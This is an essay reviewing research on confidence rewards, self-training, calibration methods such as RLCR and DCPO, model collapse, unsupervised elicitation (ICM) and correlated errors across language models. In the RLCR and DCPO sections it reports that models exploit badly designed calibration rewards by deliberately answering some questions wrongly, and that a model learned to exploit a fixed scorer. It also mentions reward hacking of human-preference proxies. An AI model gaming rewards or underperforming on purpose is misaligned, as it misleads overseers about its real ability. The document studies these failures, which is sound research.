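If both answers earn the same reward, training doesn't shift probability toward either one, whatever the size of the reward. If each answer's reward is the model's confidence in it, then $r_A-r_B=2p-1$, which is positive whenever the model is more confident in A. Discarding the less confident samples has the same effect, since it amounts to a reward of 1 for the samples we keep and 0 for the rest.

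The identity covers only the average of a single update, and individual updates still add noise. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) shows why an average of zero still helps. In its simulation, a program repeatedly estimates the centre of a bell curve from samples, then draws new samples around that estimate. One version uses 100 samples per round and has no bias. The other uses 200 but adds a small constant bias, chosen so that both have the same expected error in a single round. The biased version drifts much faster. By a simple calculation, its expected squared error after 100 rounds is about 50 times as large, because the same bias is added every round while random errors partly cancel.

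Training can also make the model more certain on individual questions even when it doesn't change the probabilities on average. Suppose there are 1,000 questions on which the model gives one answer a probability of 75% and another 25%. We sample one answer to each question and train the model until it is certain of that answer. It now gives the answer it originally favoured on about 750 questions and the other answer on about 250, so the average probabilities haven't changed, but the model is certain of every answer. If it was calibrated at the start, it is now right on only 62.5% of the questions, the same as when it was sampling before training.

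### Five rounds of self-training

Sumit and colleagues tested how much sharpening occurs in practice. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions, fine-tuned it on its own answers, and had the resulting model answer the same questions again. They repeated this for five rounds without rewarding or selecting answers. After each round, they gave the model 600 multiple-choice questions from a version of MMLU and measured its confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the option letters.

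The starting model was overconfident, with a mean confidence of 96.3% and an accuracy of 57.3%. Its confidence had little room to rise, and anything that made its probabilities less extreme would have looked like an improvement. The researchers therefore calibrated it first by fitting a temperature (about 10.5) on half of the test questions. They kept that temperature fixed and used the other half to measure how far confidence moved away from accuracy.

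After five rounds, accuracy had barely changed, at 56.7%, and AUROC had slipped only from 0.711 to 0.704, but mean confidence had drifted to about five percentage points above accuracy. Accuracy also fell from 86.7% to 80.0% on the fifth of the questions where the model was most confident. That is only about eight more mistakes on 120 questions, but it is a 50% increase, and it affects the answers that a confidence reward would favour.

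The entropy of the answers the model wrote for its own training fell by 60% over four rounds. Two features of the procedure break the conditions of the zero-gradient identity. Each round trained on every answer twice, and the sampling was truncated: at each step the program considered only the likeliest tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. A token with a probability of 95% or more was therefore certain to be chosen, which was the case at 73% of steps at the start and 90% by the end. Sumit and colleagues removed these features in turn:

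| Training procedure | Entropy kept per round | Random seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Two passes, truncated sampling (standard) | 0.795 | 3 |
| Two passes, exact sampling | 0.856 | 1 |
| Two passes over half the answers, truncated sampling | 0.881 | 3 |
| One pass, truncated sampling | 0.944 | 3 |
| One pass, exact sampling | 1.003 | 1 |

Repetition caused most of the sharpening, and truncation caused the rest. The version with half the answers has the same number of training steps as a single pass over all of them, so training less does not fully explain the benefit of a single pass. Without repetition or truncation, the entropy stayed flat, as the identity predicts, though this result comes from one seed.

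Even that version did not stay calibrated on the multiple-choice test, where its confidence ended up 7.3 points below its accuracy. Keeping the entropy of a model's written answers constant evidently doesn't keep its confidence constant on a different kind of question.

Sumit and colleagues designed the study to test whether calibration degrades before accuracy does, but only one of three seeds supported that hypothesis. The study covers one small model, and because the training included no reward, it can't show how much a confidence reward would add. It does show that a model can become more certain without becoming more accurate, even when nobody selects its confident outputs.

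### What a new temperature can repair

If training mostly shifts a model's overall level of confidence, one number per round might shift it back. Sumit and colleagues choose that number without an answer key. They measure the average entropy of the calibrated starting model's predictions on a set of questions, and after each round they pick the temperature that gives the trained model the same average. These are the ECEs at the end of training:

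| Model and training | Original temperature | Matched entropy | Temperature refitted with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, standard self-training | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| 1.7B, focal loss | 0.147 | 0.094 | 0.091 |
| 8B, standard self-training (one of two seeds) | 0.088 | 0.073 | 0.070 |
| 8B, correct answers only (one seed) | 0.247 | 0.057 | 0.059 |

The focal loss gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts well. It improved the AUROC to 0.742 but left the model underconfident, and the new temperature corrected most of the underconfidence. For standard self-training of the smaller model, the new temperature made no difference, because the drift had added so little to the ECE that even refitting with correct answers lowered the ECE by only 0.001.

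The method needs no correct answers during training, but it does need a calibrated starting model, which Sumit and colleagues used correct answers to get. It also assumes that accuracy hasn't changed. Suppose a model starts at 60% accuracy and training raises this to 80%. Matching the old entropy would bring its confidence back to roughly 60%, leaving it about 20 points underconfident. If the model had instead collapsed to answering 0 to everything, the same procedure would restore 60% confidence in answers that are nearly all wrong.

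Nor can a temperature correct a wrong first choice, so the additional mistakes among the most confident answers remain mistakes.

No single temperature can also undo the effect of majority votes on every favourite, because a full vote update adds the same amount to each favourite's log-odds, while a temperature divides the log-odds. For example, an update that raises one favourite from 60% to 80% would raise another from 95% to 98%. Undoing the first change requires a temperature of about 3.5, and undoing the second requires about 1.3. Rewards for average log-probability should be easier to reverse, because their effect is close to that of a lower temperature.

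### Whether to train on confident data

Researchers also disagree about the role of confidence when models train on text generated by earlier versions of themselves. In this field, "model collapse" means that, over several generations, a model loses the rarer parts of what it once knew and its outputs become more alike. This is different from the collapse described earlier. Some researchers think confident data causes the problem, while others propose using confidence to fix it.

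Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ForTIFAI*, take the first view. They observe that a fine-tuned model gives higher probabilities to text it wrote itself than to unseen text, and they propose to ignore tokens of which the model is already sure. The loss for a token with probability $p$ is

$$L(p)=\begin{cases}-\log p & \text{if } p\le\gamma\\ 0 & \text{if } p>\gamma,\end{cases}$$

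with a threshold $\gamma$ of 0.9 in their main tests. They motivate this with a bell curve. If we sample from it, keep only the half of the samples nearest the centre and measure the spread of what remains, the variance falls to 14% of its original value. Keeping only the outer half raises it to 186%. Generating text with a preference for likely tokens shrinks the variance in each generation, and learning more from unlikely tokens can offset this. The threshold needs care, though, since in their simulation the variance could grow without limit when $\gamma$ was too low.

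They tested the method on two language models with about a billion parameters. In each generation, the model rewrote its earlier training data and also received some new human text. They counted a model as failed when it scored below 75% on questions about the original data, where guessing scores 50%. With the new loss, models lasted 2.3 times as long, though the paper's conclusion gives 1.7.

Some of the benefit may be unrelated to model collapse. On Wikipedia text, the new loss gave Llama an average lead of 1.9 percentage points with entirely human-written data and 1.7 points after five generations of synthetic data. On that measure, it improved training in general but did not slow the decline.

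Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reach what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*. They prove that errors grow exponentially over generations without enough real data, but that a model can prevent this, even with no real data, by filtering its outputs according to its own confidence. According to Sumit and colleagues, the original base model scores several candidates for each prompt, so the scorer doesn't change during training.

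Sumit and colleagues tried a simpler version, in which the current model kept the more confident half of its answers in each round. Confidence drifted to 4.6 points above its calibrated level, but stayed within half a point of that level when the model kept a random half instead. Accuracy and AUROC were about the same either way. This was a single run, but the formula for rewards predicts drift in the same direction.

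Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* that selection can itself cause model collapse. They start with a bell curve that a program refits in each round to all the data so far, real and synthetic. Without selection the curve is stable, and with 200 new samples per round it keeps about 99% of its variance indefinitely. But if the program adds only the samples closest to some fixed target, the variance shrinks to zero and the centre moves to the target. The target might be one hospital's records, which look like a sensible standard of quality but cover only some kinds of patient.

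They also trained image generators for ten rounds, using reference images with a very uneven mix of categories. On two of three datasets, two of the three existing selection methods produced worse images than random selection. On the third dataset, celebrity faces, all three methods did better than random selection, or nearly as well, by every measure. Selecting by a biased standard is therefore risky but not always harmful.

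Much of the difference between these results depends on whether the selected answers are correct. In Qiao and colleagues' model, selection pulls the data towards a target that they assume is unrepresentative. Selecting a model's most confident answers could do the same if those answers were wrong, but would reduce errors if they were mostly right. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds a similar limit for outside verifiers, which bring early gains that level off at a point set by the verifier's bias. A confidence reward makes the model its own verifier, so the bias comes from the errors the model already makes.

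A model loses nothing by dropping the wrong answers to a question that has one right answer, but losing variety is a failure in a model that is supposed to reproduce the full range of human writing, or of patients. It also matters whether the scorer stays fixed, though it is not obvious whether a fixed or a changing scorer is safer. A fixed scorer can't grow more confident in its own mistakes, but Zhao and colleagues found that a model learned to exploit one during training. Choosing among a few finished candidates probably gives less opportunity for this than optimizing against the score.

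None of these three studies measured calibration. Their methods could work as intended and still leave a model miscalibrated. Sumit and colleagues did measure calibration and found that ignoring confident tokens kept confidence within two points of its calibrated level but did not significantly improve the ranking of answers.

### Answer keys also produce overconfidence

Checking answers against a key doesn't solve the problem either. Return to the model with two possible answers and confidence $p$ in its favourite. With an answer key, $r_A-r_B$ is 1 if the favourite is right and $-1$ if it is wrong. Over many questions a calibrated model's favourite is right a share $p$ of the time, so the average difference is $p-(1-p)=2p-1$, and the average push towards the favourite is

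$$p\,(1-p)\,(2p-1).$$

The confidence reward gave the same result. The two rewards differ on individual questions, where the answer key always pushes the model towards the right answer. If the model can learn what distinguishes the questions it gets wrong, its accuracy rises along with its confidence. If it can't, perhaps because it lacks the facts, the pushes average out and it becomes more certain of the answers it already favours without being right more often.

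Ma and colleagues measured this on Qwen3-8B. Training with an answer key raised its mean confidence on AIME 2024, measured by token probabilities, from about 88% to above 98%. These are the averages over five sets of competition problems:

| Confidence measure | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities | Answer key | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
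| Stated percentage | Before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| Stated percentage | Answer key | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

By ECE, calibration improved, because accuracy rose more than confidence did. Ma and colleagues nevertheless describe it as degenerating, and they have a point. The model became worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and its stated confidence ended up barely better than chance. A separate measure that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probabilities. (It is larger than the ECE, which shouldn't be possible under the formula in the paper, so it may be an average over the overconfident answers alone.)

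Their theoretical explanation is a little too strong. They state that any model that maximizes the reward must put all its probability on a single trajectory, but a model that divides its probability among several correct trajectories earns just as much. When an answer key determines the reward, a model can concentrate its probability on one correct trajectory without penalty, but it doesn't have to do so to maximize the reward.

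### Rewards for accurate confidence

The most direct remedy is to make the model state its confidence and include that figure in the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers, and then writes down a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $k=1$ for a right answer and $k=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

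$$r=k-(q-k)^2.$$

The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out as

$$\mathbb E[r]=p-p\,(1-q)^2-(1-p)\,q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The best confidence to state is $q=p$, which earns $p^2$. Since $p^2$ increases with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. On average, for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% earns 0.49, stating 100% earns 0.40, and stating 50% earns 0.45.

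The two terms must be weighted carefully. A model could give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated and earns 0. Under RLCR, this never earns more than a real attempt with accurate confidence, whose expected reward is $p^2$ and so is never negative. But if we double the weight of the Brier term, an answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of $0.3-2\times0.3\times0.7=-0.12$ even with accurate confidence, so the deliberate mistake earns more. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that the Brier weight must not exceed 1. They also report that models exploit badly designed rewards on realistic datasets by selectively answering some questions wrongly.

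Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on other sets | ECE | AUROC |
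|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Answer key | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training with the answer key alone, the model's ECE on HotpotQA equaled its error rate and its AUROC was at chance, as would happen if it stated nearly 100% confidence every time. RLCR fixed this but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. In a second experiment, on mathematics, RLCR lowered the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy.

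The improvement only partly carried over to other subjects, where an ECE of 0.21 is much better than 0.46 but still too high to rely on. Damani and colleagues also found that models sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. In mathematics, a separate model trained to judge the answers had the same ECE and a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67), but this approach requires running two models.

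The results of RLCR may also depend on the starting model. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* applied it to Qwen3-8B, which had already been through post-training, and found that the ECE fell but the AUROC did not rise. Before RLCR, fewer than 5% of the model's responses stated a confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence figures that the model produces, so the model had few chances to learn from low ones. The paper's solution is to fine-tune the model first on examples with a wide range of confidence figures. The target for each response is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 100% if correct and 0% if wrong. If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, a correct response gets a target of 80% and a wrong one 30%.

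### Separating confidence from accuracy

Ma and colleagues think using a single reward for both accuracy and confidence is a mistake. When an overconfident model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, making the right answers more likely also raises its average confidence, which is already too high. Improving calibration calls for lowering that average, so the two objectives push the parameters in conflicting directions.

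Their method, DCPO, gives the two parts of each output separate rewards. The tokens of the reasoning and answer receive the usual 1 or 0. The tokens that state the confidence $q$ receive

$$r_c=-\bigl|\,q-\bigl(\lambda\,\bar k+(1-\lambda)\,k\bigr)\bigr|,$$

where $k$ is the correctness of this answer, $\bar k$ is the share of correct answers in the group of samples, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Each reward affects only its own tokens. All the tokens still share the same parameters, so the separation is not complete.

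Over the same five sets of competition problems, DCPO reached an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128, while RLCR reached 56.5% and 0.139. Ma and colleagues present this as evidence that RLCR sacrifices accuracy, but the size of the loss depends on the baseline. The model trained with an answer key scored 60.4% when it only had to answer and 57.4% when it also had to state a confidence, and RLCR's average is less than one point below the second score. The loss was larger on some tests. On AIME 2024, RLCR scored 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for the model trained with an answer key in the same format. RLCR also lost about five points on a programming benchmark.

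Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's reward, which uses absolute differences, doesn't always favour accurate confidence. Suppose a model is right on 70% of its attempts at a question and can't tell which attempts are right. With $\lambda=0.5$, the target is 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. Stating 0.85 every time gives the smallest average difference, because it matches the target exactly on 70% of attempts, so the model learns to overstate its confidence by 15 points. A squared difference would favour 0.70. DCPO's ECE was still slightly lower than RLCR's, so this flaw may matter less in practice than in theory.

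### The need for correct answers

RLCR, DCPO and the preliminary fine-tuning all use an answer key, which confidence rewards are meant to avoid. We could replace the key with a majority vote, so that $k$ records whether an answer agrees with the model's most common one. The RLCR formula would then reward the model for accurately predicting agreement instead of correctness. If 90% of the samples shared a mistake, the best confidence to state for that mistake would be 90%.

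*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a related experiment that trained Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on the consistency of ten samples. The planned version failed because filtering out the low-confidence examples left nearly identical targets. Without the filter, the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.774 on new trivia questions, compared with 0.701 for token entropy. However, the model learned only to sort answers into two groups, not to give calibrated percentages. The result also comes from one small model and one seed.

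A compromise is to train without an answer key but keep a few hundred questions with checked answers for calibration. Fitting a temperature takes far fewer answers than training does, and Sumit and colleagues used only 300 questions at a time. This would correct the overall level of confidence after training, even if accuracy had changed. It would not correct the mistakes that training had reinforced, and the checked questions must resemble the ones the model will be given.

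## Confidence where no answer can be checked

Measuring calibration takes known answers, so setting aside a few hundred questions for it works only if someone can check them. Confidence rewards would be most useful where nobody can, which is also where calibration is hardest to establish. How much this matters depends on why the answers are missing. A fact may exist but cost too much to check. Most people may believe something false, so an answer key they wrote would contain the same mistake. Or the output may be a value judgement, a tone or a habit, which has no accuracy to measure.

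### Facts that are costly to check

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, propose internal coherence maximization (ICM) for tasks that people can't label reliably. A pretrained model labels a set of claims as true or false without an answer key, and then trains on its own labels. ICM doesn't ask how confident the model is in each label by itself. It asks how well the model can predict each label from all the others. For a set $D$ of claims $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, this mutual predictability is

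$$\mathcal P(D)=\sum_i\log p\bigl(y_i\mid x_i,\,D_{-i}\bigr),$$

where $D_{-i}$ stands for the other labelled claims, which the program puts in the prompt as examples. The score is high when all the labels seem to follow one rule. Unfortunately "label everything true" is also a rule, so ICM subtracts the number of logical contradictions $\mathcal I(D)$:

$$U(D)=\alpha\,\mathcal P(D)-\mathcal I(D)$$

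$\alpha$ sets the balance. Labels contradict each other if two different answers to the same sum are both labelled true, or if reply A is labelled better than B and B better than A.

The search usually starts from eight claims with random labels. At each step the program picks a claim, gives it the label the model rates as more probable given the other labeled claims, repairs any contradictions and recomputes $U$. The program keeps the new label if $U$ has risen and may keep it even if $U$ has fallen, though this becomes less likely as the search goes on. It can return to a claim later and change its label.

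Wen and colleagues compared ICM's labels with labels from other sources, using Llama 3.1 models. These are the accuracies on new examples:

| Task | Correct labels | Crowd workers' labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution right? (GSM8K) | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
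| Which of two bloggers is male? | 80.5% | – | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The blog task is closest to the method's intended use. Each question has a correct answer, but the people Wen and colleagues recruited guessed it only 60% of the time, while ICM's accuracy was within a percentage point of that from training on the correct answers. The 68% on Alpaca measures agreement with human opinion, because the test answers are majority votes among four people.

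The team also had a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of replies, then used the labels to build a reward model and train an assistant. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored this assistant as highly, on average, as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The assistant trained on Sonnet's labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. When the researchers tested the Sonnet reward models directly, those trained on human labels did better on average once there were 5,000 human labels.

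ICM's labels were no better than guessing on one task, which Wen and colleagues designed to be impossible. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and nothing in a model's idea of a good poem points to that rule. The method can only find concepts already salient to the model.

Later tests make the successes look less special. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53–93% of the gap between a bare model and one prompted with correct labels. Presumably the examples mostly show the model what the task is. Feeding the model's own labels back in as examples (bootstrapping) and removing contradictions closed 83–100% of the gap. But when the training set grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, correct labels added roughly ten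 percentage points of accuracy, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly added nothing or fell to near-chance accuracy. These methods can bring out what a model knows, but at that scale correct labels probably teach it something new.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM itself. When they ran the published code on Alpaca with the original settings, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the program had finished labelling 256 examples. This pattern of gains followed by collapse is familiar, and without an answer key nobody would have known to stop at 75%.

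Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder tests in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They used bootstrapping instead of ICM because it takes much less compute and is about as accurate. In one test, the model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a maths problem, and the prompt mentioned that a professor favoured one of them, picked at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra exclamation marks or a change of tense reduced accuracy much less, probably because they are less salient to the model than a professor's opinion. In real use, a distraction like this might go unnoticed, and Canavan and colleagues warn that the failure could then remain undetected until it did serious harm.

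### Popular false beliefs

Popular misconceptions are a particular problem for ICM because they can be as coherent as the truth. Suppose we label 100 claims on a subject full of misconceptions. If the labels follow the truth, the model predicts each label from the others with a probability of 80%. If they follow popular opinion, the probability is 90%. Neither set of labels contains a contradiction, so the comparison depends on mutual predictability. This is $100\log 0.8\approx-22$ for the truth and $100\log 0.9\approx-11$ for popular opinion, so ICM scores popular opinion higher.

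*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) defends ICM and similar methods on theoretical grounds. It treats coherence as a way to avoid overfitting, and argues that a pretrained model gives the best available guarantee because it approximates the process that generated the data better than anything else we have. This is reassuring if that process mostly produces true statements. But *Why Language Models Hallucinate* says the training text "inevitably contains errors and half-truths", and Kadavath and colleagues cautioned in 2022 that their experiments couldn't separate the truth from what humans say.

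ICM's 90.9% on TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite misconceptions, is evidence against this worry, but the figure overstates how well ICM resists misconceptions. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the consistency rule for this dataset uses the correct labels. Answers to the same question must share a label if the answer key gives them the same one, so if a question comes with four wrong answers and one is obviously wrong, the rule marks the other three as false too. This leak can't explain the whole score, because Wen and colleagues report only moderately worse results without the rule.

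Canavan and colleagues found a clearer failure on statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. When they asked whether each statement was factually correct, almost every method produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The model evidently distinguished political leaning more easily than accuracy, and the wording of the question didn't change which of the two the labels followed.

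### Confident errors that recur

A model can also be confidently wrong about things it knows. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly. They added a harmless preamble to these questions, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and collected the ones the model then got wrong. Between 10% and 40% of these errors passed the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The result held whether certainty was measured by token probabilities or by how much sampled answers agreed in meaning.

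In one test, instruction tuning made Mistral more confident in its errors. About a fifth of the base model's errors had a probability of at least 50%, while about a fifth of the tuned model's errors had a probability of at least 90%. *HACK* (2025) calls such errors "certainty misalignment" and also finds them in instruction-tuned and larger models.

The errors are partly systematic. Simhi and colleagues compared the questions Llama got confidently wrong under two different preambles. On trivia, the overlap was 27%, compared with under 4% for randomly chosen errors. A majority vote would therefore tend to reward the same mistakes each time the question came up, at least while the preamble stayed similar.

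On harder questions, agreement among a model's answers can be a weak sign that they are right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, audited GPT-4.1 using runs by 53 students who had each drawn 50 answers per question. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, at least 80% of the answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. High-agreement answers were therefore right 52% of the time, barely better than the model's overall accuracy of 48%. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and these runs didn't ask it to reason first. A smaller model that did reason was wrong in 28% of its high-agreement cases, which is much better but still far from what 80% agreement suggests.

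Asking a different model can fail to catch such errors, because models often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this using existing answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

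Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how much a second model helps. If two models wrongly accept a share $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If each model accepts 20% of false claims ($p_1=p_2=0.2$) and their errors are independent, both will accept 4% of them. A correlation of 0.25, the average Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' text answers, doubles that to 8%. In the worst case they found, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Pairing models from different families barely helped. With one method of reading the models' internal states, it lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced jointly accepted false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

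Their work also shows the limits of a consistency rule like ICM's. Take the claims "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, we know without an answer key that they share an error. If both accept only the first, they are just as wrong, but there is no contradiction to reveal it. Enforcing consistency removes errors that show up as contradictions but can leave the others in place. Gorbett and colleagues note that almost all the errors made by a model trained to be consistent are ones that produce no contradiction.

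### Value judgements, tone and habits

The definition of calibration compares a model's answer with the correct one, but there is no correct answer for a joke, an opinion about taxes or a habit of opening replies with a compliment. The model still assigns probabilities to such outputs. If it opens 70% of its replies with a compliment, that figure describes its behaviour, and no observation could show that it should be 60%.

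We could replace a question whose answer can't be checked with one whose answer can, such as what share of people would approve of a reply. Calibration on the new question would show only that the model predicts approval well. If a model predicts that 90% of readers will prefer a flattering reply, and 90% do, it is perfectly calibrated, but that doesn't show that it should flatter them and so isn't a reason to reinforce flattery.

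Confidence scores don't reliably distinguish facts from opinions, either. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with political opinions that have no right answer. An ideal method would give the solutions extreme scores and the opinions scores near the middle, so almost all the variation in scores would come from the maths. A method that treated the two alike would get half its variation from the maths. Every method without labels for the task stayed below 60%, though some did poorly because they gave the two kinds of text different average scores, rather than because they treated them alike. Bootstrapping was good at telling right solutions from wrong ones but was still overconfident about politics.

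In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM directly to moral judgements. On a sample from a large collection of everyday cases, ICM's labels matched the crowd's at least 81% of the time for all four models tested. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons of how pleasant two experiences are. These results are evidence that base models contain a good deal of information about common moral opinion. The collection's creators describe it as a record of what participants thought, so the scores can't show that the judgements are right.

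In a second result, ICM made errors on 4.1% of statements about the rights of different groups, compared with 9.9% for chatbots. That is a large improvement, but a model can score well on this test by affirming every right for every group, so a method that tends to give all claims the same label has an advantage.

For open-ended work there is a further cost, because sharpening removes variety that nobody wanted to lose. Suppose a model asked for a poem picks one theme 20% of the time and eight others 10% each. Rewarding whole-output probability acts roughly like lowering the temperature:

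| Temperature | Share of the most common theme | Share of each other theme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 1/2 | 33% | 8% |
| 1/4 | 67% | 4% |
| 1/8 | 97% | 0.4% |

Giving the most likely answer more often would improve a model's results on a maths question if that answer were right, but with poems the only effect is that nearly everyone gets the same theme.

Few studies measure this effect directly, since most experiments with confidence rewards use mathematics, science or code. Even in those subjects, models developed unwanted habits, such as repeating phrases. Yang and colleagues report that rewarding low entropy can also make a model leave out the words that connect one step of reasoning to the next. The study of harmful prompts mentioned at the start comes closest to testing dispositions. In that study, majority votes strengthened whichever behaviour was already dominant.

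### Whether other rewards are less biased

A defender of confidence rewards can reply that every alternative introduces an outside bias. Human raters have tastes and blind spots, and models learn to exploit them. Reward models trained on human preferences pick up these flaws, and Yang and colleagues warn that reward hacking becomes a bigger problem as training relies more on such substitutes. A confidence reward involves no rater, so it can't teach a model to please a careless one.

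There is some evidence for this. ICM's labels beat crowd workers' labels on Alpaca, but labels from GPT-4o, which had extensive post-training, did no better than the crowd workers' labels. Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data used in post-training may have limited GPT-4o's performance. Human feedback doesn't preserve variety either. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which models wrote less varied code than their training data contained, and the effect was strongest in models trained on human feedback.

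I think the reply is right about where the bias comes from, but it proves less than it seems to. Raising the frequency of a habit from 70% to 98% changes the model a great deal, even if the model already had the habit. The score itself can also be biased, as self-certainty is with respect to length. Majority votes and ICM are less exposed to this because they ignore how an answer is worded. A confidence reward also can't correct a bias the model already has, whereas raters can when their mistakes differ from the model's. Raters can also ask for something the model would never have come up with, such as poems about the sun.

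Wen and colleagues suggest that people write the principles, the model labels which of two replies follows each principle better, and people check whether the model has understood the principles. This seems a sensible division of labour because people still choose the principles. We can also often check on a sample whether replies follow a stated principle, which makes calibration meaningful again.

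### Overconfidence without misalignment

Tim Hua, an AI safety researcher, argues that overconfidence could be disastrous even in well-intentioned AI systems. The first systems powerful enough to transform society might confidently but wrongly judge that a technology they develop or an institution they design is safe. He thinks overconfidence is a neglected problem and a more natural result of training than elaborate deception. He is fairly hopeful about a remedy because pretraining should already teach a model to be calibrated on each token, so the task is to draw out that calibration more generally.

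Base models are calibrated on short answers, but the evidence is weaker that this extends to questions whose answers can't be checked. Their calibration breaks down once they write out their reasoning, and judging a new technology takes a lot of reasoning. Next-token calibration is also about predicting text, so a base model asked whether an untried design is safe estimates what a writer would say next. That estimate may be a poor guide to the design's safety if no writer knows the answer.

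Hua suggests forecasting as a benchmark, which has the merit that the world eventually supplies the answers. He doubts that there is enough data to train on, and worries that a good forecaster might still be badly calibrated about its own work. The second worry seems well founded, given that every model Barkan and colleagues tested overestimated its chances on programming tasks. Nor would several forecasting models necessarily check one another. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. (Some correlation is unavoidable when forecasters face the same surprises. Two that answered 50% to everything would make identical errors.)

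One objection to Hua is that any AI capable enough to be dangerous would notice its overconfidence after a few mistakes and correct for it. Another is that overconfident systems would fail at their own plans, which would give us some warning. Both are plausible for work that produces quick and frequent results, such as programming. They are much weaker for a decision that comes up once, like whether to release a new technology, because the system has no earlier outcomes to learn from. A confidence reward could still be computed for such a decision, and it would make the system more confident in its first judgement with no result to test it against.
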